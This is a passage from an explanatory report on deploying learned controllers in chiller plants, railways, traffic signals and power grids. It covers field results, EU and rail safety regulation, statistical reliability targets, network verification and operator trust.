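The team had no accurate simulator of the plant, so BCOOLER learned from the plant's own records, and then from its own experience while running it. Every five minutes it went through these steps:

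1. It generated up to about 100,000 combinations of settings, all of which obeyed 59 written limits on commands. For example, a chiller's water temperature had to be between 40 and 52 °F (about 4 to 11 °C).
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination over the next 15 minutes, and also 24 measurements with limits of their own, such as temperatures and flow rates.
3. The program discarded any combination that seemed likely to break one of those 24 limits. It added a safety margin equal to the spread (the standard deviation) of the ten predictions. With a limit of 45 °F, a prediction of 44.6 and a spread of 0.6, it would discard the combination, because 45.2 is over the limit.
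4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a margin for uncertainty. About 5% of the time it tried a promising one that the networks were unsure about, in order to learn from it.
5. The building management system then ran its own safety checks and could change the command before passing it to the equipment.

BCOOLER chooses actions by searching through predicted outcomes, so it closely resembles model predictive control. But it learned to make those predictions through training, rather than relying on a physical model that engineers built for each site.

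Control returned automatically to the old rules if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount or found no permitted action, and either company could also switch it off by hand. Someone at Trane had to flip a switch to restart it, which prevented rapid swapping between the two controllers. Each chiller could switch on or off at most once every two hours, to keep it from starting and stopping too often. Looking two hours ahead was hard for the networks, and the team left the number of running chillers to a hand-written rule.

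Writing the limits took a lot of work. The facility managers could easily tell whether a given situation was acceptable, but nobody had ever asked them to list every unacceptable one in advance. Some of their limits contradicted each other, and at times BCOOLER had no permitted action. At other times the old rule-based controller took actions that BCOOLER's limits forbade. The team found such cases by comparing the two controllers' decisions, then worked with Trane to relax the limits.

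Learning from the old controller's records was also a problem because its rules had kept many settings constant. The networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and the building's load without using the settings, so their predictions looked accurate but were useless for choosing an action. The team wrote tests for this, such as checking that predicted energy use changed in the right direction when a second chiller came on. It then cut the inputs from 176 measurements to 50. It also trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although it had about ten times as much from the old rules. This is good evidence for the earlier doubt about offline data.

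In each three-month experiment, BCOOLER and the old rules controlled the cooling on alternate days. The analysis left out the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. BCOOLER used 9% less energy than the old rules at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the first site as the university and the second as the commercial complex. BCOOLER stayed within the 24 limits on measurements most of the time, about as often as the old rules did.

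The comparison was fairly demanding because engineers had tuned the old rules before the experiments began. The percentages apply to the chiller plant, not the whole building's energy bill. Savings were smaller on hot days with heavy loads, when the equipment ran near its capacity and left the controller fewer options. The experiments took place between the cooler and warmer seasons, so savings over a whole year could be different. At one site savings also grew over time, and the team can't tell how much of this came from learning, software fixes during the experiment or cooler autumn weather.

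Some of BCOOLER's choices made physical sense. It often ran the cooling towers harder, which used more power there but saved more in the chillers. It also learned to correct for badly calibrated sensors. Where a chiller's thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one on the main pipe, BCOOLER set the chiller to 47 °F to get 45 °F in the pipe. This shows the value of limiting the temperature in the pipe rather than the chiller's setting. A 45 °F cap on the setting would have forbidden a harmless action and wasted energy.

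Little has been reported publicly since. The 2026 survey still uses Luo and colleagues' work as its case for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, and describes it as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. The survey also does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source. That may be too strict, since Luo and colleagues write that BCOOLER's core algorithm is similar to the one in the data centres. Whether or not the data-centre system counts as reinforcement learning, it bases its choices on learned predictions.

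*A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) describes a policy for four chillers that serve nine buildings at an Australian university. The policy plans with a 24-hour forecast and carries out only the first step of each plan. The reported saving is up to 28% against a rule-based baseline. Because that figure is a best case, it doesn't show an improvement on BCOOLER's averages over three months.

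### On the railway, a model proposes and a checker verifies

BCOOLER could occasionally break a temperature limit without hurting anyone. A train that hits an obstacle can hurt people, so railway engineers have looked for a design in which safety doesn't depend on the learned part. Henon (2025) presented one for the International Union of Railways (UIC) in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*. The system has to tell from a camera at the front of a train how far the track ahead is clear.

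A neural network looks at the image from one camera and marks where it believes the track runs. A conventional program, the checker, then does the following:

- It looks for the edges of the two rails along that path in the image from a second camera.
- It tests whether the lines could be real rails, which have to be parallel, 1,435 mm apart, and within the normal range of curves and slopes.
- It calculates the distance to the end of the verified path, or returns zero if any test fails.

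For safety, this distance must never be longer than the track that is actually clear. To show this, engineers argue that any path that passes the tests is clear track, that the distance formulas are right, that the code implements them correctly and that the hardware runs the code reliably. The argument includes no claims about the network. CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026), a summary by the French firm that carried out the study, also bases safety on the checker alone.

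The argument then depends heavily on its first step, Henon's claim that only clear track can look like two parallel lines that far apart in front of a train. That seems too strong, because a low object between the rails could leave both visible. The design makes the safety argument much easier to inspect, but someone still has to find every such exception.

A poor network can make this system useless, but it doesn't make it dangerous. The team trained its network on only 650 images from a train simulation game and reached about 90% accuracy. If one image in ten failed the checks, a train that analysed an image every second would get a false zero about six times a minute. Henon calls the work a proof of concept, not a product.

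According to Henon, the design works best when an answer is easier to verify than to find. Grid switching fits well because a program can check one proposed combination of changes far faster than it can search every combination. The design helps much less when nobody can write down what a correct answer looks like.

### Learned dispatching above the interlocking

A learned train dispatcher wouldn't need a new checker, because the existing interlocking would check its decisions. The policy's state would be the trains' positions and delays, its action would be which train goes next, and its reward might be minus the total delay. It would replace the conventional traffic management software that dispatchers use.

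Delays can still get very bad. Consider a single-track line with two passing places, each with room for two trains. If a policy fills the western one with eastbound trains and the eastern one with westbound trains, no train can move forward. The interlocking would accept every route leading to this deadlock because each route is safe. A second checker could detect the problem by simulating each proposed order of trains before a signaller or the route-setting program requests any routes.

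A learned controller inside the interlocking would help decide whether a signal may clear. It would add little, because engineers can already write out the rules for conflicting routes in full, and a single mistake could cause a collision. It would also have to meet the strictest railway software standards. By contrast, Braband and Schäbe expect that an assistance system normally needs no safety integrity level if a person can always override it, though a risk analysis has to confirm this. A person can probably always override an advisory dispatcher, but may not be able to override a closed-loop one that acts faster than they can follow.

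### Advice from the cyber agencies

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives owners voluntary advice on these choices. Nine government agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued it jointly, with CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, listed first. Operational technology means the programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, including signal cabinets, grid control systems and building management systems.

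The agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems. This doesn't rule out a language model like the one Zou, Yang and colleagues put in charge of ten junctions in China, as long as it only picks signal phases and separate equipment prevents conflicting green lights.

For everything else, CISA and its partners recommend that owners:

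- consider whether an established technology would do the job before choosing AI;
- limit active control by AI without a human in the loop;
- set thresholds at which the system returns to non-AI control, for example when the AI's performance falls too low;
- add the AI's new ways of failing, and how to bypass or replace it, to their existing safety and incident procedures.

The second point is hard to apply to traffic signals, where nobody can approve a decision every few seconds. The agencies do allow some closed-loop operation, since they ask owners only to "limit" it. They also suggest safety thresholds and readings from alternative sensors as points where a person can step in. For a signal, that probably means alerting an engineer when a queue passes a set length.

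Their advice on networks is harder to accommodate. They prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving outside systems permanent access to it. Such designs work for shadow running, and for advisory mode if a person enters the approved action. A closed-loop controller in a vendor's cloud must send commands back into the network, so an owner who follows this advice would want to run the policy on site.

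### How the choice sets the legal class in the EU

In the European Union, the same design choice affects how heavily a system is regulated. The EU's AI Act puts the heaviest duties, including risk management, technical documentation and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. Annex III, one of the Act's lists of high-risk uses, covers critical infrastructure. According to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the list includes AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating road traffic or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A learned controller for traffic signals or a grid is therefore high-risk under Annex III only if it is intended as a safety component.

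The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July, changed the definition of that term. A component now qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, meaning that its "intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks" to people's health and safety or to property, or if it endangers people or property when it fails or malfunctions.

A new paragraph excludes from safety components any system used solely for the non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation, service efficiency, user assistance, convenience or quality control. Most learned controllers seem to fit that description, but under the next paragraph, a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. A vendor therefore can't avoid the high-risk class just by describing the system as optimisation in the manual.

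Much therefore depends on what the fixed safety layer would stop. Here is one plausible reading, which no court has tested:

| What the policy controls | What a bad decision could do | Likely class |
|---|---|---|
| Green times, with fixed pedestrian and clearance times | Long queues | Probably not a safety component |
| Pedestrian and clearance times as well | Release traffic while people are still crossing | High-risk |
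| Switching of grid lines | Overload lines or cause a blackout | Uncertain, and possibly high-risk |
| Chiller settings in one building | Discomfort and wasted energy | Probably outside Annex III |

Grid switching is the hardest of these. Protection relays save the equipment by disconnecting lines, but this can cause a blackout and endanger people who depend on electricity.

The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification, a system with human involvement can still be high-risk under the AI Act, because its class depends on its intended purpose. An advisory tool could therefore be high-risk even if it needs no safety integrity level under Braband and Schäbe's rule of thumb.

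None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* from ERTICO, the European association for intelligent transport. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the date the rules start to apply to Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which fall under Annex I. ERTICO gives "traffic management infrastructure" as an example of what the 2027 date covers. That is broader than the law, under which only safety components count.

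There may be a gap between the two dates. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* reports that the new exclusion for optimisation applies only from 2 August 2028. If that is right, the owner of a traffic or grid controller would have to rely on the definition alone for eight months. The regulation's preamble would help, because it explains that a system intended solely for performance optimisation has no safety function. An owner who plans to go live in that period should have a lawyer check this.

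The EU's rail interoperability law is listed in Annex I, Section B of the AI Act, and only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to products covered by the laws in that section. Most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems will apply to railway equipment that uses machine learning only if the EU writes them into railway law.

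## Getting safety approval, with rail signalling as the strictest case

Railways have their own approval process, and power grids have one for some automatic equipment. Owners of traffic signals and buildings may not need anyone else's approval for control software.

| System | Who approves | What they approve |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | In the EU, a national safety authority, or the EU's railway agency for vehicles that run in several countries | A whole vehicle or fixed installation |
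| Power grid | In North America, a reliability coordinator | Schemes that act on the grid automatically |
| Traffic signals | The road authority that owns them | Cabinets and monitors, tested against device standards |
| Buildings | Usually nobody | Inspectors check equipment such as boilers, but not the control software |

A road authority tests its cabinets and conflict monitors, as Washington State does, but its own engineers normally decide the green times. A city could therefore approve a learned controller itself, as long as the controller only changes green times within limits that the cabinet already enforces. Building owners have even more freedom. The two companies and the facility managers agreed among themselves what BCOOLER was allowed to do. That makes approval quick, but nobody independent is looking for mistakes.

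### Automatic schemes on the power grid

A remedial action scheme is equipment that detects a particular problem on the grid and responds without waiting for a dispatcher. Suppose a power station feeds a city through two lines, and neither can carry the station's full output alone. If one line fails, the scheme cuts the output to a level the other can carry. A learned controller that switched lines or changed generation on its own would probably count as such a scheme in North America. An advisory tool would not, because a dispatcher carries out its suggestions.

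*Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), a standard from NERC, which sets reliability rules for the North American grid, requires a scheme's owner to get approval from the reliability coordinator before putting the scheme into service. The coordinator, which oversees the grid across a wide area, normally has four months to review the scheme, and the owner must resolve every reliability issue the review finds.

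The owner must list the conditions that trigger the scheme and the actions it takes. The coordinator then checks that the logic connects the right actions to the right conditions and that the scheme won't interfere with others. Unless the scheme's possible impact is limited, the owner must also show that the grid would stay stable, with no overloads, if a faulty component set the scheme off by mistake.

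A learned controller fits these rules badly because its policy may respond to thousands of measurements in combinations that nobody has listed. An owner could make the review manageable by limiting the policy to, say, ten switching actions, allowed only when a line is above 95% of its capacity. The coordinator could then study what each action would do at the worst possible moment.

Updates to the scheme's logic also need a new approval unless they only correct an existing error, though changes to settings don't. In NERC's example, the owner of a scheme that arms itself when the flow on two lines passes 500 megawatts may lower that threshold to 450 without a review. Retraining alters thousands of numbers at once and can change which action the policy takes in a given condition, so a coordinator would very likely treat it as new logic. Because a review can take up to four months, an owner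 could retrain the policy perhaps two or three times a year. A policy that kept learning in service would never have a stable version to approve.

NERC also wrote the standard for schemes that rarely act. The owner has to analyse each operation within 120 days, including whether the scheme responded as designed. A controller that could act every five minutes, like the programs in RTE's contests, would give the owner up to 288 operations a day to analyse.

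### What a rail authority approves

The French rail safety authority, EPSF, set out its first thoughts on machine learning in *Artificial intelligence* (October 2023). It said that an authorisation covers an entire vehicle or fixed installation, and that equipment containing a learned model will not get a separate one. A vendor therefore can't get a policy approved once and then sell it to every railway. Each applicant has to show what the policy does in its own installation, and an independent third party checks the argument.

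The basic rule is that a change must not make the railway less safe overall. An EU regulation from 2013 gives applicants three ways to show that they have dealt with a hazard:

- follow codes of practice, which are mainly standards and official specifications;
- compare the new system with a similar one that has proved safe in service under the same conditions;
- estimate the risk explicitly, from how often the hazard would occur and how much harm it would do.

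A learned model in a safety role has trouble with the first two. EPSF knew of no requirements for machine learning in the French rules. A comparable system needs a record in service, and Gabler and Hiremath knew of no interlocking or train protection system that used AI when they wrote *Missing the Mark?*, a 2024 paper on safety targets for Australian railways. That leaves explicit estimation, for which the regulation supplies numbers.

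If a failure could directly cause a catastrophic accident, typically one that kills several people, the applicant can stop reducing the risk once the function fails no more than 10⁻⁹ times an hour, or once in a billion hours. For a critical accident, which typically affects very few people but kills at least one, the limit is 10⁻⁷, or once in ten million hours. The regulation also allows a less strict target if the applicant can show that the less strict target still maintains the country's existing level of safety. This exception could greatly help a learned system that replaces a person, because people make mistakes far more often than once in a billion hours.

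### Safety integrity levels

Engineers divide a target like this among the parts of a system. In Gabler and Hiremath's example, a signalling system may fail to detect a train at most 5 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour. The system has 8 interlocking units, 60 axle counters (which count wheels in and out of a stretch of track), a power supply and a communication link. Divided equally among these 70 parts, the target is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ failures an hour for each.

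A function's safety integrity level (SIL) depends on how often it may fail dangerously. In European rail standards, a SIL 4 function must have fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour, and each level below allows ten times as many, up to 10⁻⁵ for SIL 1. Interlockings and train protection usually need SIL 4. Functions with little or no part in safety fall below SIL 1, in a category called Basic Integrity.

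Engineers can calculate a hardware system's failure rate from the known failure rates of its components. Software doesn't wear out, but an error in it produces the same wrong answer whenever the same inputs occur in the same state, and nobody can look up how often that will happen. The SIL therefore determines how rigorously developers must specify, write, test and review ordinary software, and how independent the reviewers must be. The standards don't ask developers to measure its failure rate.

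No one tests a conventional interlocking for a billion hours to show that it meets the 10⁻⁹ target, because the process used to develop its software also counts as evidence of safety. Developers of learned software may feel that this is a double standard, but their software can't be developed through that process.

### The chain from requirement to code to test

Suppose an interlocking may clear signal 12 only when points 7 are locked in the straight position. Developers turn this rule into a software requirement, assign it to a component and write a few lines of code. They test those lines with the points straight, reversed and stuck halfway. An assessor can trace the requirement to its code and tests, or trace a line of code back to the requirement behind it.

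A network trained to do the same job might contain 10,000 numbers, none of them specific to points 7. Changing one of them could affect the decision at every signal. According to CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), the software standard known as EN 50716, the basic difficulty is that developers can't trace system requirements to parts of a trained model, and the training data will probably not include every possible input.

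The usual measures of test coverage don't help with a neural network. For conventional code, testers check that their tests have run every branch. The code that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds, so a single test can exercise nearly all of it. A tester with 100% coverage would still know almost nothing about how the network responds to other inputs. Gabler and Hiremath point out that a trained network also can't meet the rule that source code must be readable, understandable and testable.

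People write the training program and the software that runs the finished model, and they can develop both in the normal way. The chain breaks only at the trained numbers, but those determine the model's behaviour.

### EN 50716 and its draft amendment

A table in EN 50716 gives recommendations for software architecture techniques at each SIL. It lists "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" as "NR", not recommended, for SIL 1 to SIL 4, and makes no recommendation for or against it at Basic Integrity.

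A developer can still use a technique rated NR, but must write down the reasons in the quality assurance plan, and the assessor may accept them. The developer has to persuade the assessor from scratch, whereas an assessor must accept an approved combination of techniques if the developer has applied it correctly. The same table recommends "safety bag" techniques at all four levels. A safety bag is an independent monitor that stops unsafe outputs, much like the checker in Henon's design.

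The draft amendment about AI that CENELEC circulated in April 2026 won't make approval easier for a learned controller. The foreword to CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026) states that the amendment "does not introduce new technical requirements", and the NR entries stay as they are. Most of the new material is about AI tools that help engineers write code, tests and documents. The draft clarifies that the table of techniques covers software that runs on the railway and doesn't directly apply to these tools.

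The draft also keeps the 2023 edition's four challenges, which it describes as problems that nobody can yet be confident of solving:

1. *Complete and accurate training data.* The data must include enough cases to make it very unlikely that the railway will produce one they don't represent.
2. *Verifying the trained software.* Engineers can't tell how much their tests have covered, or make up for it by analysing the code.
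3. *Validating what the model has learned.* A model is useful because it generalises to cases that nobody specified, but for those cases there is no specification to check it against.
4. *Adversarial attacks and missing causality.* A small change to an image can completely change how a model classifies it, partly because the model has learned correlations rather than causes.

BCOOLER's early networks, which predicted energy use while ignoring the settings, had the causality problem.

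CENELEC's assessment has barely changed in more than two years, except that it dropped a sentence from 2023 describing AI components as limited to industries without rigorous software verification.

The amendment is still a draft. Comments were due by 26 June 2026, and voting at the Serbian standards institute closed on 5 June (ISS, *Railway Applications*, 2025). A catalogue entry for the draft, also titled *Railway Applications*, gives 25 April 2027 as the publication date. Anyone who applies for approval before then will be working with the 2023 text.

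### The French authority's conditions

EPSF's note is more useful to an applicant than the standard because it describes what a learned model would need to be approved. However, EPSF says it has no expertise in machine learning and presents the note as a basis for discussion rather than a set of rules.

EPSF considered models that supply information to a conventional program or to a person. It left aside models that make the safety decision themselves, because that case needs more study. A learned interlocking would belong to this excluded case, but a learned dispatcher normally wouldn't, since the interlocking makes the safety decision.

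EPSF would want four things:

- *A provable accuracy for each output*, within stated conditions such as speed, light and weather.
- *Monitoring in service*, to check that the accuracy lasts.
- *Replayable behaviour*, so that investigators can reproduce what the model did in an accident.
- *Explainable errors*, so that people can examine a particular output critically and find out why it was wrong.

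The first condition applies only to outputs where a mistake could be dangerous. EPSF's example is a camera system that reports what is in front of a train. If it reports a person, an animal, a tree or a rock, the train applies its emergency brakes. If it reports smoke, the train speeds up to the permitted maximum so that it doesn't stop beside a fire. Mistaking a tree for a rock does no harm because the train brakes either way, but mistaking a person for smoke could kill someone. The applicant therefore has to prove the accuracy of "no obstacle" and "smoke" separately, because an average over all the categories would hide their individual figures.

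For a signal controller, the equivalent might be how often the policy proposes to skip a phase with people waiting, rather than how often it picks the best phase.

Monitoring is necessary because a model can become less accurate without anyone changing it. Cameras age, a new windscreen may have a different tint, and the railway may install a type of signal mounting that wasn't in the training images. EPSF asks whether anyone can monitor such changes continuously and whether the certification should be reviewed periodically, but it doesn't answer either question.

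To replay an event, investigators need the model as it was at that moment and the inputs it received. For now, EPSF concludes that learning must stop before the model enters service and that a robust recorder, like an aircraft's black box, must keep the inputs. BCOOLER would not have met the first condition because it learned while running the plant. A frozen policy loses some performance if conditions drift, but if the policy keeps changing, investigators may examine a different version from the one that failed.

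A specialist team can take weeks to explain an error and can hire outside help. After a serious incident, though, someone has to decide quickly whether to suspend every identical system, and a person using the model's advice may have only seconds. Even a well-trained person can't catch every kind of error. For example, if a model that looks for cracked rails misses one, the person gets no report to question.

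### How many failure-free hours

One of EPSF's open questions is how many tests an applicant would have to run. In their conference paper *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues at EPSF find it hard to envisage a formal proof of a model's accuracy, so they assume the argument will be partly statistical. Simple arithmetic shows how hard a statistical argument would be to make.

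Suppose dangerous failures happen at random, at a constant rate of *λ* per hour. The probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). If a test runs for *T* hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of *λ* that makes this probability 5%:

e^(−*λT*) = 0.05, so *λ* = ln(20)/*T* ≈ 3/*T*

An applicant who wants to show a rate below 10⁻⁹ therefore needs about 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure.

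| Target, failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one unit running nonstop | Time for 1,000 units, if their hours were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ (limit for SIL 2) | 3 million | 342 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ (critical accident) | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic accident) | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

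These are the best cases, because they assume no failures. After one failure the bound rises to about 4.7/*T*, so the test has to run more than 50% longer to reach the same bound. If the team retrains the policy to fix the fault, the earlier hours apply to a different policy, so strictly the count goes back to zero.

Accuracy figures that sound high can fall far short of these targets. Gabler and Hiremath suggest that a model reading trackside marker boards might be allowed a one-in-100,000 chance of missing a board in any third of a second. They convert this to about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ failures an hour, but they divide by the number of checks in an hour instead of multiplying. At three checks a second, a model makes 10,800 an hour, which gives about one miss every nine hours. Many of those misses would be harmless because the model checks the board again a moment later, but the miss rate is still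 about a hundred million times the failure rate they calculated.

A thousand computers, each simulating a thousand times faster than real time, could produce three billion simulated hours in about four months. But this would only bound how often the policy fails in the simulator. The bound would apply to the railway only if rare situations came up in the simulator as often as they occur on the railway, and engineers know least about those situations.

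### Why a shared policy doesn't give independent hours

Running a thousand hardware units for an hour gives about as much evidence of reliability as running one unit for a thousand hours, because each unit wears out separately. A frozen policy copied to a thousand trains has the same faults on every train. If a certain light from low sun on a wet rail makes the policy fail, every copy will fail in that light. If no train in the fleet has run in that light, the fleet's hours, however many there are, provide no evidence about how the policy handles it.

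A thousand trains running on one line for one summer will never encounter snow. If they ran across a whole country for several years, they would encounter far more situations and provide much better evidence, though still less than a thousand independent tests would.

A formula from survey statistics gives a rough estimate of the loss. If the results of *m* units have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, they provide about as much evidence as *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent units. With a correlation of only 0.01, a thousand trains provide as much evidence as about 91 independent ones, and the 342 years in the table become about 3,800. With a correlation of 0.1, they provide as much as about ten.

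Shared failures are also more severe. Worn relays at separate junctions usually fail on different days, but a fault in a shared policy could appear at every junction on the first icy morning, when the control room has the fewest people to spare.

### Proving properties of small networks

One reply to this arithmetic is that a proof can replace test hours. Neural-network verification is a group of methods for proving that a statement about a network's output holds for every input in a range, including untested ones.

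Here is an invented policy, far smaller than a real one, that decides whether a main road keeps its green. There are *m* cars queuing on the main road and *s* on the side road, where the first car has waited *w* seconds. The policy calculates

score = max(0, *m* − 2*s*) − max(0, *w* − 60)

and keeps the main road green if the score is above zero. The city wants the side road always to get its turn once someone has waited 90 seconds.

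Suppose *m* is at most 20, *s* is at least 1 and *w* is at least 90. The first part of the score is then at most 18, and the second part is at least 30. The score therefore can't exceed −12, which proves that the policy switches for every combination in the range. But if the main-road queue can reach 40, the first part can be as high as 38 and the score can be +8. The method has found a real fault and the exact situation that causes it. With 40 cars on the main road and one on the side road, the side-road driver could wait 90 seconds and still not get a green.

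A real network contains hundreds or thousands of these "max" terms. Each either passes a value on or outputs zero, so 300 of them have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verification programs avoid checking most of these combinations by calculating with ranges, as above, and splitting a range only where the answer is unclear. This can work well for a small network with few inputs. As networks grow, the ranges become too loose to prove anything, or the splitting takes too long.

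CENELEC's draft therefore goes too far when it rules out static analysis for all trained software. A compact policy that reads a dozen queue lengths can be analysed this way. EPSF's staff had image recognition in mind, where a proof is much harder because nobody can specify which possible images contain a person.

The main weakness of the reply is that a proof needs a precisely written rule, and if engineers can write the rule, they can often enforce it in a fixed safety layer whatever the policy does. For the side road, the cabinet could force a switch at 90 seconds. Verification adds most where overriding the policy would be disruptive, or where the owner wants to know in advance how often the fixed layer would step in. It also has a big practical advantage over test hours, because engineers can rerun a proof after each retraining, while the count of failure-free hours has to start again.

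A proof about the neural network, like a fixed checker, helps only if the measurements are right. A proof about outcomes, such as queue lengths, also depends on a forecast of how traffic responds.

For ordinary code, EN 50716 recommends formal proof at SIL 1 and 2 and highly recommends it at SIL 3 and 4. But in 2026 it still has no accepted way to credit a proof about a trained network. The stated reason for keeping the amendment so limited is the lack of mature standards for verifying AI. An applicant could include such a proof in the written justification for using a technique marked NR, but acceptance would then depend on the assessor's judgement.

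### Evidence from before the test

The other reply is that an assessor already has evidence before testing begins. Earlier versions may have run for years, the team may have a good record, and a proof may have ruled out some kinds of failure. The assessor can use Bayesian statistics to combine this evidence with test hours.

It helps less than one might hope when the target is 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure before testing that a policy has no dangerous fault. The cautious assumption about the other 10% is that the policy fails slightly more often than the target allows, since that would be the hardest case to detect. To become 95% sure that the policy meets the target, the assessor would still need about 750 million failure-free hours, or 85,000 years for one unit, which is a quarter of the original figure. An assessor who started out 95% sure would need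 no test, so the result depends almost entirely on whether anyone can justify the starting figure.

Decades of service give assessors some grounds for trusting the process used to develop conventional interlockings. Learned controllers have no such record yet in rail safety functions. Evidence from a previous version is also weaker for a learned controller than for ordinary software, where an engineer can list which lines have changed, because retraining may change every number in the network.

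### Targets that testing can reach

Testing becomes realistic when the target is less strict. If drivers currently make a certain mistake once in 100,000 hours (an invented figure), and the authority accepts that rate as the existing level of safety, a system that takes over that task needs about 300,000 failure-free hours of testing. Three hundred trains could collect those hours in six weeks of nonstop running, though they would need longer to cover a full range of weather. For lines that have no train protection, Gabler and Hiremath suggest that a railway might install a simple learned system without proving any target, because it could only improve on what exists, provided that nobody relies on it for safety.

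The same is true of route setting, the job just above the interlocking. A learned dispatcher in closed-loop operation might repeatedly request unsafe routes, and Gabler and Hiremath warn that the interlocking could eventually accept one. Interlocking software that rejects a request will reject it again in the same circumstances, but a policy that makes many strange requests would exercise parts of the software's logic that human dispatchers rarely reach. The interlocking's hardware can also fail at random. For this reason, some conventional route-setting software has had to meet SIL 2.

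Gabler and Hiremath describe three ways to handle a learned version:

- Give the policy a measurable limit, such as fewer than one unsafe request in 1,000 hours.
- Pass every request through a second, independent interlocking built to SIL 2.
- Switch the policy off if the interlocking rejects more than one of its requests in 24 hours.

The second and third options would let the railway treat the policy as having no safety function. That puts it at Basic Integrity, where EN 50716 does not advise against machine learning. But a second interlocking is expensive to build and maintain, and switching the policy off returns the work to human controllers, perhaps at a busy moment, which may not be safer.

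To show that the policy meets the limit of one unsafe request in 1,000 hours, a railway would need about 3,000 hours without one, or four months on a single control area. It could collect most of that evidence in shadow running by checking each recorded request against a copy of the interlocking's logic. But the old dispatching would still determine where the trains are during shadow running, so the policy would have to be in control for the last part of the test, with one of the other two safeguards in place.

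## Earning the trust of control-room operators

Most learned tools for the power grid only give advice, so a dispatcher who doesn't trust one can ignore it, even if it has passed every technical test.

### What a dispatcher does about an overloaded line

Suppose a line reaches 108% of its limit on a windy afternoon, and an alarm appears on the dispatcher's screen. The dispatcher checks that the reading is real, works out where the power is coming from and looks for a remedy. Reconfiguring a substation costs almost nothing but pushes power onto other lines. Turning down a wind farm is more predictable, but it costs money and another plant has to make up the difference. The dispatcher simulates the most promising options and checks that the grid could still withstand the loss of another line. The dispatcher then phones substation staff, power stations and sometimes neighbouring grid companies.

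Dispatchers do most of this exploring by hand and from experience, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the European research project AI4REALNET. Control rooms have mostly coped with a more complicated grid by adding applications and screens. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020), a paper from RTE, warns that the mental load on operators is becoming hard to manage.

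Operators have less time to respond to a larger overload because it heats the power line faster. A slight overload may leave them 10 or 20 minutes, and a severe one perhaps a minute, before a relay disconnects the line, which can set off a blackout.

After a blackout, the transmission company has to answer to its regulator, and the dispatcher on shift has to explain each action to investigators. A dispatcher who followed a program's advice without understanding it would struggle to explain why the action was taken.

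### Why good advice can look wrong

Much of a learned policy's advantage comes from sequences of actions, such as the two or three substation changes that cleared the Dutch overloads in the 2022 study by Viebahn and colleagues. The first action in a sequence may not look like an improvement.

In an invented example, a learned controller relieves an overloaded line by changing the grid layout in two steps. Step one lowers the flow on line A from 108% to 103% of its limit but raises line B from 85% to 98%. Step two, ten minutes later, brings both below 90%. A dispatcher who knows only about step one sees line A still overloaded and line B now near its limit. If another line fails before step two, the dispatcher has to handle the failure with a grid layout that they didn't choose and may never have seen.

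*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2022) divides a dispatcher's trust in a program that proposes actions into three parts. The program gains credibility by explaining its proposals. It is reliable if it acts consistently in similar situations and signals when a situation is beyond its abilities. Intimacy, the paper's term for the working relationship, grows slowly and is hard to restore once lost. Dispatchers can adopt a surprising proposal as regular practice if it works, but a proposal that looks wrong and comes without an explanation damages their trust.

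### The contest on trust

Marot and colleagues ran a contest in the summer of 2021 as part of RTE's Learning to Run a Power Network series. The 100 participants wrote programs to run a simulated grid through 24 separate weeks, while an opponent disconnected a line about once a day for two to eight hours. When a program had low confidence in its own actions, it could send the operator an alarm identifying which of three regions was in danger.

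To discourage constant alarms, the organisers gave each program an attention budget, which represented how much of the operator's attention it could still use. Each alarm reduced the budget by 1, and the budget rose by 1.5 a day, up to a maximum of 3, while the program sent no alarms. A program that had used up its budget therefore had to wait 16 hours to send another alarm.

A week without a blackout earned the full 100 points for alarms. A blackout without a valid alarm cost 200 points. To be valid, an alarm had to come between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout, since a later one leaves no time to study the problem and an earlier one is too vague. The score for a valid alarm was

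score = 100 × [1 − ((*L* − 35)/25)²] × *F*

where *L* is the warning time in minutes, and *F* is 1 if the alarm named the right region and 0.67 if it didn't. (The published formula lacks the square, but the published scores follow this version.) A warning 20 minutes ahead in the right region earned 64 points. Alarms made up 30% of the total score, and the cost of running the grid the other 70%.

| | Winner | Runner-up |
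|---|---|---|
| Weeks completed, out of 24 | 16 | 16 |
| Blackouts with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
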